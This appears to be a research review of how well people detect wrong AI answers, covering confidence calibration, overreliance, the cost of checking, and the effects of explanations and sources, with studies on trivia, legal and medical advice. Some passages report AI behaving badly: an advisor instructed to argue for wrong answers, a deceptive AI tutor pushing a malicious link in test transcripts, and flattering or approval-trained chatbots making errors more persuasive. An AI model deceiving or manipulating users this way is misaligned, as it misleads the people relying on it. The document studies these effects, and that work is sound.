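Participants' own answers did not improve, however. After judging the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question, they chose their own, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. The AI's overall accuracy was about 50%, so people tended to reject its answers on questions where it was less accurate. These figures imply that they rejected roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3, similar to that for their confidence ratings.

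Readers had nothing better to put in place of the answers they rejected. Matching the wording to the model's confidence couldn't change that, because a reader who sees "I am not sure the answer is B" still doesn't know whether to choose A, C or D. Doubt is more useful outside the laboratory, where a patient who doubts an AI summary can call the clinic.

### Newer models

The models in this study are now several generations old. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and puts the AUC of models' confidence mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That range includes the figures from Steyvers and colleagues, so the confidence that models could convey to readers does not seem to have become much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

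How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy also depends on when the model gives it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem, using AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, the AUC for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.79. Gains on questions of factual recall were modest.

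An AUC in this range limits how useful a model's confidence can be, even to a reader who takes it in perfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* simulates a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To cut errors to 5% of the answers it still gives, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

Ordinary users are more likely to see a model's stated confidence, in words or percentages, than its internal probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Hard questions are also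 the ones on which non-experts are least able to notice overconfidence.

These papers test models, not readers, so they don't show whether people who read explanations from current models would still have an AUC of about 0.6. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers could do worse on the remaining mistakes if those are harder to spot.

### Preferring an AI's legal advice

Confidence can also be measured by asking people which advice they would act on. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 288 lay people were shown legal advice from either a language model or lawyers. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the AI's advice. In the third experiment, participants were better than chance at identifying which texts came from the AI, so the preference can't be explained by a complete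 inability to tell the two kinds of text apart.

The third experiment tested only whether people could recognise an AI's style, which is a different skill from recognising bad advice. A tenant who correctly guesses that a chatbot wrote a letter about her deposit still doesn't know whether the letter is right about the law.

### How people rate their own work with AI

People often have to judge the quality of work they did with an AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. The problems require no legal knowledge. Participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated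 how many they had got right.

On average, participants using ChatGPT thought they had solved 16.5 problems but had actually solved 13.0. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI solved 9.5 on average, so ChatGPT probably helped. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have scored slightly higher by copying its answers. They also overrated ChatGPT, estimating that it would have solved 17.7 problems alone. They may therefore have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT.

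Participants' confidence in an answer was a weak guide to whether it was right. It averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The AUC was 0.62 (0.5 is chance), close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people who only read explanations. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence predicted correctness no better than chance. Many participants had not worked through the problems at all. About 59% described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply, and roughly three-quarters of all messages were mostly copies of the question.

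Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), and their AUC was no higher.

One possible explanation is that people had no reason to take the estimate seriously. In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate estimates and included a group that worked without AI.

| Group | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Overestimate |
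|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

A promised bonus did not remove the overestimate, but the bonus was only 50 pence. More surprisingly, people with and without AI overestimated themselves by almost the same amount on these problems. Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the error to AI use, but this comparison doesn't support that. AI use raised people's scores by about 3.6 problems and their estimates by about 3.5.

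People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-point final test, and on average every group predicted too low. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 points, and the group with ordinary AI help by 0.53. The AUC of their confidence was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, and did not differ significantly across the groups. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves probably depends a good deal on the task, and any effect of AI is hard to isolate without a group that works alone.

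### Skill and self-assessment

People who are bad at a task usually overestimate themselves the most, while the best performers tend to underestimate themselves. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that it disappeared when people used AI. They reached this conclusion by fitting a statistical model to their first study and to the earlier data from people without AI:

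share a person thinks they solved = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, on a scale where Φ(θ) is the share of problems they actually solve. The function Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. The bias b shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction, and the noise σ determines how closely estimates follow skill. If σ is 1, everyone is off by the same shift. If σ is larger, the estimates of strong and weak performers move closer together, which produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

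Without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With AI, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. Putting these values into the formula shows what they mean for two people who each attempt 20 problems:

| Problems solved | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, low scorers overestimate their own performance and high scorers underestimate theirs. With AI, both groups overestimate how well they did.

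The conclusion depends on the model, though. In the raw figures for people with AI, the lowest scorers still overestimated their scores by about 4.5 problems, and the highest scorers by only 1.7. The lowest scorers also misjudged their scores more in both groups of the second study. Under the model, the difference in the first study comes from the shared bias and from the fact that nobody can claim more than 20 correct answers. AI also made people's scores more alike, which leaves less variation in skill for their estimates to reflect.

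### Does experience correct confidence?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people lose confidence in an AI system that keeps giving them wrong answers. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options. They got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers had instructed the advisor to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned the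 correct answer after every conversation.

The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or no feedback. The last question was always one the student had answered correctly with great confidence, so the AI had to argue for the wrong answer. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using adults recruited online who all got feedback. The table shows the share of people who ended up with the advisor's answer on the last question.

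| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

(The third experiment also had groups who saw only a one-line hint, which the table leaves out.)

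Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the advisor. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is the opposite of what you'd expect if errors reduced reliance, but it could be chance. With feedback, people relied less on the advisor that had been wrong, though after four straight errors it still persuaded 61% of the students in the first experiment. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advice and lose it when they see errors, rather than building trust as the system proves reliable.

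Feedback showed people the advisor's track record but did not make them better at judging its arguments. On the last question of the first experiment, the AI persuaded 82% of students when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, but the difference was not significant.

Jones and colleagues also pooled conversations in which the AI disagreed with the person and its record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. People were persuaded in 81% of cases when the AI was right and 71% when it was wrong. If staying unpersuaded counts as rejecting the AI's answer, d′ is about 0.3, the same low figure as before. Almost all of this sensitivity came from people who already had a firm opinion. The researchers estimate that right answers persuaded people more often than wrong ones by about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% confident in their own view,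 and by about one point among those who were 50% confident. That is bad news for non-experts, who mostly ask about things they are unsure of. Even a firm opinion does not always help, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Earlier studies found that people can sometimes learn how good an advisor is without feedback. The advice in those studies was often a number, such as the year of a historical event, and a wild guess is easy to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest that an advisor who can talk at length may be able to explain away an implausible answer.

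In some ways, the task was harder than ordinary use. The AI argued for the side it was assigned, and few real systems are wrong every time. Participants also had only five short conversations and earned nothing extra for being right, so people with more at stake might have been more careful.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how much people adjust when they see exactly how often a system fails. They showed 577 adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, and would receive $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the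 tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so a bid of $0.25 suggests that the person thinks success is about as likely as failure.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid as a share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid only slightly less after seeing more failures. The tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while bids fell by only 12. Bids are an imperfect measure of confidence in the tool, because cautious people bid low on any gamble, and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

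The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that can't draw three connected boxes seems less predictable. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, not a significant difference. AI systems often fail at tasks that people find simple, and these participants didn't seem to penalize the tool more for such failures.

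### Learning to be less certain

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, tested feedback on people's own confidence. They asked people to predict others' incomes, and classed 90.6% of the 128 participants in their first study as overconfident. In a second study, 159 people made 20 predictions and learned whether each was right and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Accuracy and calibration then improved among those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but not among those who continued without AI. Cau and Spano attribute the improvement to people adopting the AI's predictions and confidence scores too readily, rather than to better judgement.

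Copying an AI's level of confidence can nevertheless leave people better calibrated after they stop using it. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells, learning the truth after each one, and then another 100 for which they saw the predictions of an AI that was 94% accurate. In the final phase they had no feedback and no AI.

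All participants saw predictions from the same AI, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were overly cautious and understated its accuracy. A second saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and that group's expected calibration error fell by 0.046.

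The explanation lies in how the novices began. They were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. The researchers described this with a slope, α:

log-odds of the truth = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

A slope (α) of 1 means that stated probabilities are as extreme as they should be, and a lower slope means that they are too extreme. β, a general tilt towards one answer, was small. In the group that saw the cautious AI, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore β, cells that these novices called 95% likely to be blasts were blasts about 70% of the time at first and about 83% at the end.

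The well-calibrated AI provided no such correction. More than 80% of its corrected probabilities were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. That much certainty was appropriate for a system that was right 94% of the time, but too high for a novice who was right 70% of the time.

Accuracy at telling blasts from other cells rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, and the group with the cautious AI did not become better than the others. The researchers also checked whether the novices in that group had learned which cells deserved less certainty. After mathematically removing any overall shift in confidence, they found hardly any improvement, and no more than in the group that saw no probabilities. The novices had become less certain about everything, which improved their calibration because they had been too certain to begin with. The final test came in the same session,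 so the study can't show whether the improvement lasts.

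## Why wrong answers get past the reader

Becoming less certain about everything, as the blood-cell novices did, doesn't help a reader identify which answers are wrong. To reject a wrong answer, she has to doubt it, look into it, find the error and act on what she found, and she can fail at any of these steps.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and distinguishes between doubting an AI's answer, checking it and relying on it. A user can doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or reject it without having found an error. The paper is mainly concerned with AI systems that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot, whose users are trying to get something done rather than to test the system. All 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked its answers,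 two examined whether they doubted them, and none examined all three. No study varied the subject matter, so researchers know much less about which kinds of wrong answers get through than about how often they do. For example, it remains unknown whether people look harder at content in which AI systems often make mistakes, such as citations.

### No reason to look

People in ordinary conversation seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them, according to earlier research that Blanchard and colleagues cite. A fluent wrong answer gives no such prompt. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although a customer who thought to check could easily have found the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website. Developers also train models on people's approval, which can make wrong answers more convincing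 because raters may reward an answer that merely persuades them.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied when people decide to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and showed them the chatbot's answers, three of which were right and three wrong. Participants could consult any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites, as opposed to AI tools, on all six questions, and 63 did so on none.

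People were no more likely to open a website after a wrong answer than after a right one. Most participants said afterwards that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but if that feeling had been a good guide, they would have checked the wrong answers more often. General trust in chatbots was a better predictor of checking, and people with high trust visited fewer websites.

People were also more likely to visit websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. On those questions they rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. This looks like general scepticism. (Participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the answer.)

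A warm manner had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Half the participants used a chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", and they agreed with wrong answers more often than the others did. Yazan and colleagues stress this result, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (0.66 in log-odds, compared with 0.72 for wrong answers), though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot tells them, right or wrong.

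One experiment in the review by Blanchard and colleagues was designed to separate these possibilities. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that supplied a mix of correct and invented answers. They measured both sensitivity and response bias (c), the readiness to accept or reject an answer. They report that people were less susceptible to the invented answers when the chatbot was polite. This does not necessarily contradict Yazan and colleagues, because politeness is different from warmth. The result would show better sensitivity only if people still accepted the correct answers.

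People can better choose which answers to check if they see a signal that differs between right and wrong answers. In one condition of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants saw an indication of the model's uncertainty about its output, and they consulted outside sources more when the model was wrong than when it was right.

### The cost of checking

Even a reader who has some doubt may decide that checking is too much trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often the result of such a choice, and that human thinking does not make it inevitable. In its simplest form, their argument is that a person checks an answer when

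p × L > C

Here p is the person's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and C is the effort of checking, in the same units as L.

Overconfidence in a chatbot can stop people from checking its answers even when they weigh the costs sensibly. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep £200 of her deposit. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, and a wrong answer would cost her the £200, so her expected loss is £10. Reading the rules would take an hour that she values at £15, so she doesn't check. If she knew that the chance of a wrong answer was 10%, her expected loss would be £20, and she would check.

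Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. The researchers changed how hard it was to check the suggestion:

- Some participants saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. In hard mazes, they accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggested exit. In easy and medium mazes, the highlighting made no detectable difference, presumably because people could solve those mazes without much trouble anyway.
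- Others got the same path as written directions ("left, left, up"), which are tedious to follow. They did no better than people who got no path.
- For a small group of 15 people, the path changed colour where it went through a wall. Their average overreliance was zero.

In the fourth study, 114 people received a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. Highlighting the path, which made checking easier, had a larger effect in this task than raising the bonus (2.47 compared with 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model).

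Highlighting the path also made people more accurate overall in hard mazes, which suggests that it improved their judgment and didn't just make them reject more suggestions. The bonus result covers only cases where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show whether well-paid participants also rejected more of its correct suggestions.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 145 of the 199 participants opened websites for either all six questions or none, and the inequality may also explain this. If nothing about an answer shows whether it is wrong, p is the same for every question. The stakes were also the same, at ten pence a question, and the effort was probably similar. A person who finds it worth opening a website for one question should therefore do so for all six.

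A reader can check a claim by glancing at one source or by spending an afternoon in a library. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) presents an economic model in which more effort spent on verification lowers the chance of a false answer. In its numerical example, the cost of checking grows with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A quick look is then worthwhile for almost any question, but thorough checking is worthwhile only when the possible loss is large.

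### Looking without the knowledge to see the fault

Anyone who traces the path in a maze can see whether it goes through a wall. For most questions that non-experts put to an AI system, looking may not reveal the fault, so the inequality needs another term. If q is the chance that checking exposes an error when there is one, checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > C

If the tenant has only a 50% chance of understanding the rules well enough to spot a mistake, her expected saving falls from £20 to £10, and checking is no longer worth the hour. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how users describe their own habits, people who did not verify answers mostly seemed to lack the expertise to do so.

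Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to measure AI systems, but it also tested how far effort can replace expertise. Specialists wrote the questions, and the researchers gave them to skilled non-experts who had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Specialists in the right field got 65%, and the best AI system tested at the time, based on GPT-4, got 39%.

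The 34% result shows that intelligence, time and a search engine may not be enough to settle a specialist question directly. It doesn't measure how often non-experts detect errors, because answering a question from scratch is harder than judging an answer that comes with its reasoning. More recently, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions from GPQA's hardest subset to lay people, who could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Individually, they got 38% right, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini. The correct answer was always the first option, which may have helped the lay people a little.

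Searching can even make a wrong answer look better. One of the six questions Yazan and colleagues used was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. A reader who searches will find the same name and may take it as confirmation. Participants who opened more websites were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so searching probably helps more with ordinary questions. But searching can also mislead people about news. The researchers cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

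People who consulted more AI sources, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest checking with another AI tool. However, the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who tend to consult several AI tools may be better at such questions to begin with. AI systems also often make the same errors.

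Participants who were more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do detectably worse when it was right. They did not open more sources, so perhaps they made better use of what they read. Their advantage across all questions was small and could be due to chance.

### Starting from the AI's answer

A reader who sees an answer before thinking about the question may base her own judgement on it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Many chatbot users see the AI's answer first, unlike the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who began by giving their own.

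Xu and colleagues tested whether people and AI systems could catch each other's mistakes, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. These included factual searches, comprehension of long texts, specialist science and transcripts in which an AI might be behaving deceptively. On the test questions they analysed, which excluded one source that was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among lay people was right 49.9% of the time. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so lay people would have corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors.

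The researchers then focused on the questions where the model was least confident, since human help should be most useful there. They kept 122 of these questions for testing, and the model answered 37.7% of them correctly. One group of people answered alone. A second group of 46 saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For a third group of 59, the model split each question into sub-questions, gave people the ones it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer.

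| Condition | Accuracy when the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Shown two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Given sub-questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the two candidates raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to overreliance, but some difference would appear even without it, because when the main answer is wrong, the correct answer often isn't on the screen, and a reader who correctly distrusts both candidates still has to find it herself. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance.

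The rate at which people took the model's suggestions is better evidence. People took a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If not taking a suggestion counts as rejecting the model's answer, d′ is about 0.46, slightly above the 0.3 found repeatedly in studies of confidence. This figure is approximate because taking the model's second candidate also counts as following the model, and that candidate was sometimes right when the first was wrong.

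On average, people who saw the model's answers were no less accurate than those working alone, even when the model was wrong. But in the wider set of 191 questions where the model was unsure, there were 15 on which both candidate answers were wrong and the people who saw them got the question wrong, although most of those working alone had got it right. Eight of these were factual searches. Xu and colleagues think people used the suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions. They also noticed that people favoured the first candidate and sometimes missed a correct answer in second place. Only a few people answered each question, so some of the 15 reversals probably happened by chance. On 18 other questions, both candidates were wrong but the people who saw them still got the right answer.

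The sub-questions produced no comparable difference between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people answering without seeing the model's answers, although the interface did show the model's proposed answer to each sub-question and its confidence. It did not propose a final answer to the whole question. The sub-questions also brought no significant gain whether the model was right or wrong, so this result is weak evidence that hiding an AI's answer makes people better judges of it.

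Splitting a question into sub-questions sometimes left out what people needed to judge. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the task into ten sub-questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In all three sets of deception transcripts, every final answer produced this way was wrong.

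### Judging and using health advice

Health advice is a useful test because non-experts often know something about common ailments. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot about five complaints and asked whether they thought the advice was accurate. The advice was wrong in five of the exchanges.

| Complaint | Recognised the wrong advice as inaccurate | Thought it was accurate |
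|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 27.0% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 21.7% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 11.3% |

(The remaining participants were neutral.)

Across all answers, people called the wrong advice inaccurate 58% of the time and the right advice inaccurate 14% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 1.3, far higher than in the experiments with trivia and exam questions. Familiarity with the complaints probably helped, as did the survey's direct question about accuracy, which gave people a reason to check that chatbot users often lack. The figure depends on only five pieces of wrong advice, and the researchers decided which advice was wrong without asking a clinician.

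In an earlier, much less encouraging study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians graded an AI's answers to patients' questions, and 300 non-experts then saw a selection in three experiments. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and slightly easier to understand. They often said they would follow the advice.

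Using a chatbot well takes more than recognising bad advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which lay people decided whether symptoms called for emergency care, an ordinary medical visit or care at home. Their accuracy was 54.8% before consulting ChatGPT and 54.2% afterwards. With a symptom-checking app, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%.

ChatGPT's users seem to have become more cautious without becoming better judges. The share of home-care cases they recognised fell from 16.3% to 8.1%, while the share of emergencies they recognised rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, though the second change was not statistically significant. Those using the app improved mainly on home-care cases. They switched answers only 37% of the time when the app correctly contradicted them, and 28% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. This gives a d′ of about 0.25, which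 means they were only slightly able to tell correct advice from wrong advice. They gained mostly because the app was usually right when they were wrong.

The AI's own advice is also often wrong. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such decisions and found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. Newer models may do better, but a better model doesn't guarantee better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study of 1,298 people in which models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but lay users working with them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Those users did no better than people relying on their usual resources. Accuracy in that study was lost mainly in the interaction between model and user, so counting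 how many wrong answers people accept would miss much of the problem.

### Real users have more at stake

Experiments may exaggerate how easily people accept wrong answers. Participants answer questions that somebody else chose about illnesses they don't have, often for small payments. Real users have reasons to care about the answer. They can choose to ask about things that chatbots handle well, and they can wait a week and ask a friend.

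Some evidence supports this. People in the maze study accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger, and Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Motivation Gap* that incentives improved both people's checking of visual misinformation and their ability to tell it from the truth. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check an AI's response, and a quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they decide whether to verify based on the possible consequences. However, people may check less often than they say in such studies.

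People who can choose their questions will see fewer wrong answers than participants in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, if they ask only about subjects on which the AI is reliable. But people usually ask because they don't know the answer, and Jones and colleagues found that people in that position were hardly any better at resisting wrong answers than right ones.

People sometimes miss an AI's mistakes even when the stakes are high and checking is easy. Lawyers are experts who can look up a citation in minutes, and they have a great deal to lose by citing a court decision that doesn't exist. Yet Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations invented by AI, and that a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows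 how many lawyers used AI and caught its mistakes. The lawyers who missed the mistakes probably never suspected that a citation might be invented.

Higher stakes raise L in the inequality, which makes people more willing to check, but don't raise q, the chance that a non-expert who checks will find the fault. Asking someone with the right knowledge does raise q, but most experiments leave out that option. A patient with chest pain can ring a clinic, where a nurse may immediately spot an error the patient couldn't. The patient still has to decide to ring, and fewer than half of the people in Denecke and Gabarron's survey recognised that the advice about chest pain was wrong.

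## Whether explanations, sources and warnings help people check

People who get medical advice from a chatbot and don't call a clinic have to judge the advice from what is on the screen. Besides the answer, the screen usually shows an explanation, a warning that AI can make mistakes, and often some links. These can all change how much people believe the answer, but they help people check it only if they widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

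### Explanations that allow verification

Researchers hoped that explanations would show people when to distrust an AI system. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI has to say whether a maze has a route to the exit. If it says yes and draws the route, the reader only has to trace it to check the answer.

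Most explanations in experiments instead show which details influenced the AI most, for example by highlighting words in a film review that it has classed as positive. In Fok and Weld's illustration, the AI highlights early praise for the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are a believable reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the reader to reject the answer. Highlighting works much better when an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm.

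Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and check whether people with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Doing better than people alone is not enough, because an explanation could achieve that by persuading people to copy a more accurate AI. In five of the 29 results, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with AI help did better than both. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when shown just the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been reported, which weakens this evidence that explanations help by allowing verification.

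An explanation can also let readers check only part of an answer. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, readers can tell that the route is wrong, but not whether another exists. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them helps little, and Fok and Weld predict that readers would need to see the shortest route to each. Readers must also know what a valid step looks like, which is easier for a maze than for a tax ruling.

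People who can always tell when an AI is wrong still have to find the right answer themselves. Suppose an AI is right on only 10% of questions, but its explanations always let people tell which ones. Someone who can solve 80% of the questions alone would get 82% right with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who can solve 50% would get 55%.

### Explanations that make every answer more believable

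Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources by giving 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with real AI tools. Theta was right half the time. Some answers came alone, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both.

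| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first d′ is negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the values.

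Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and the small rise in their ability to tell the two apart (d′) could be due to chance. When a wrong answer came without sources, adding an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

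Explanations can still seem to help if the AI is usually right. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted answers at the same rates, explanations would have raised the share of correct decisions from 63% to 72%. Sources would have raised it only to 69%, even though they did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Some explanations did help people spot errors, because they contradicted themselves. The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations,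 compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the three questions where they occurred.

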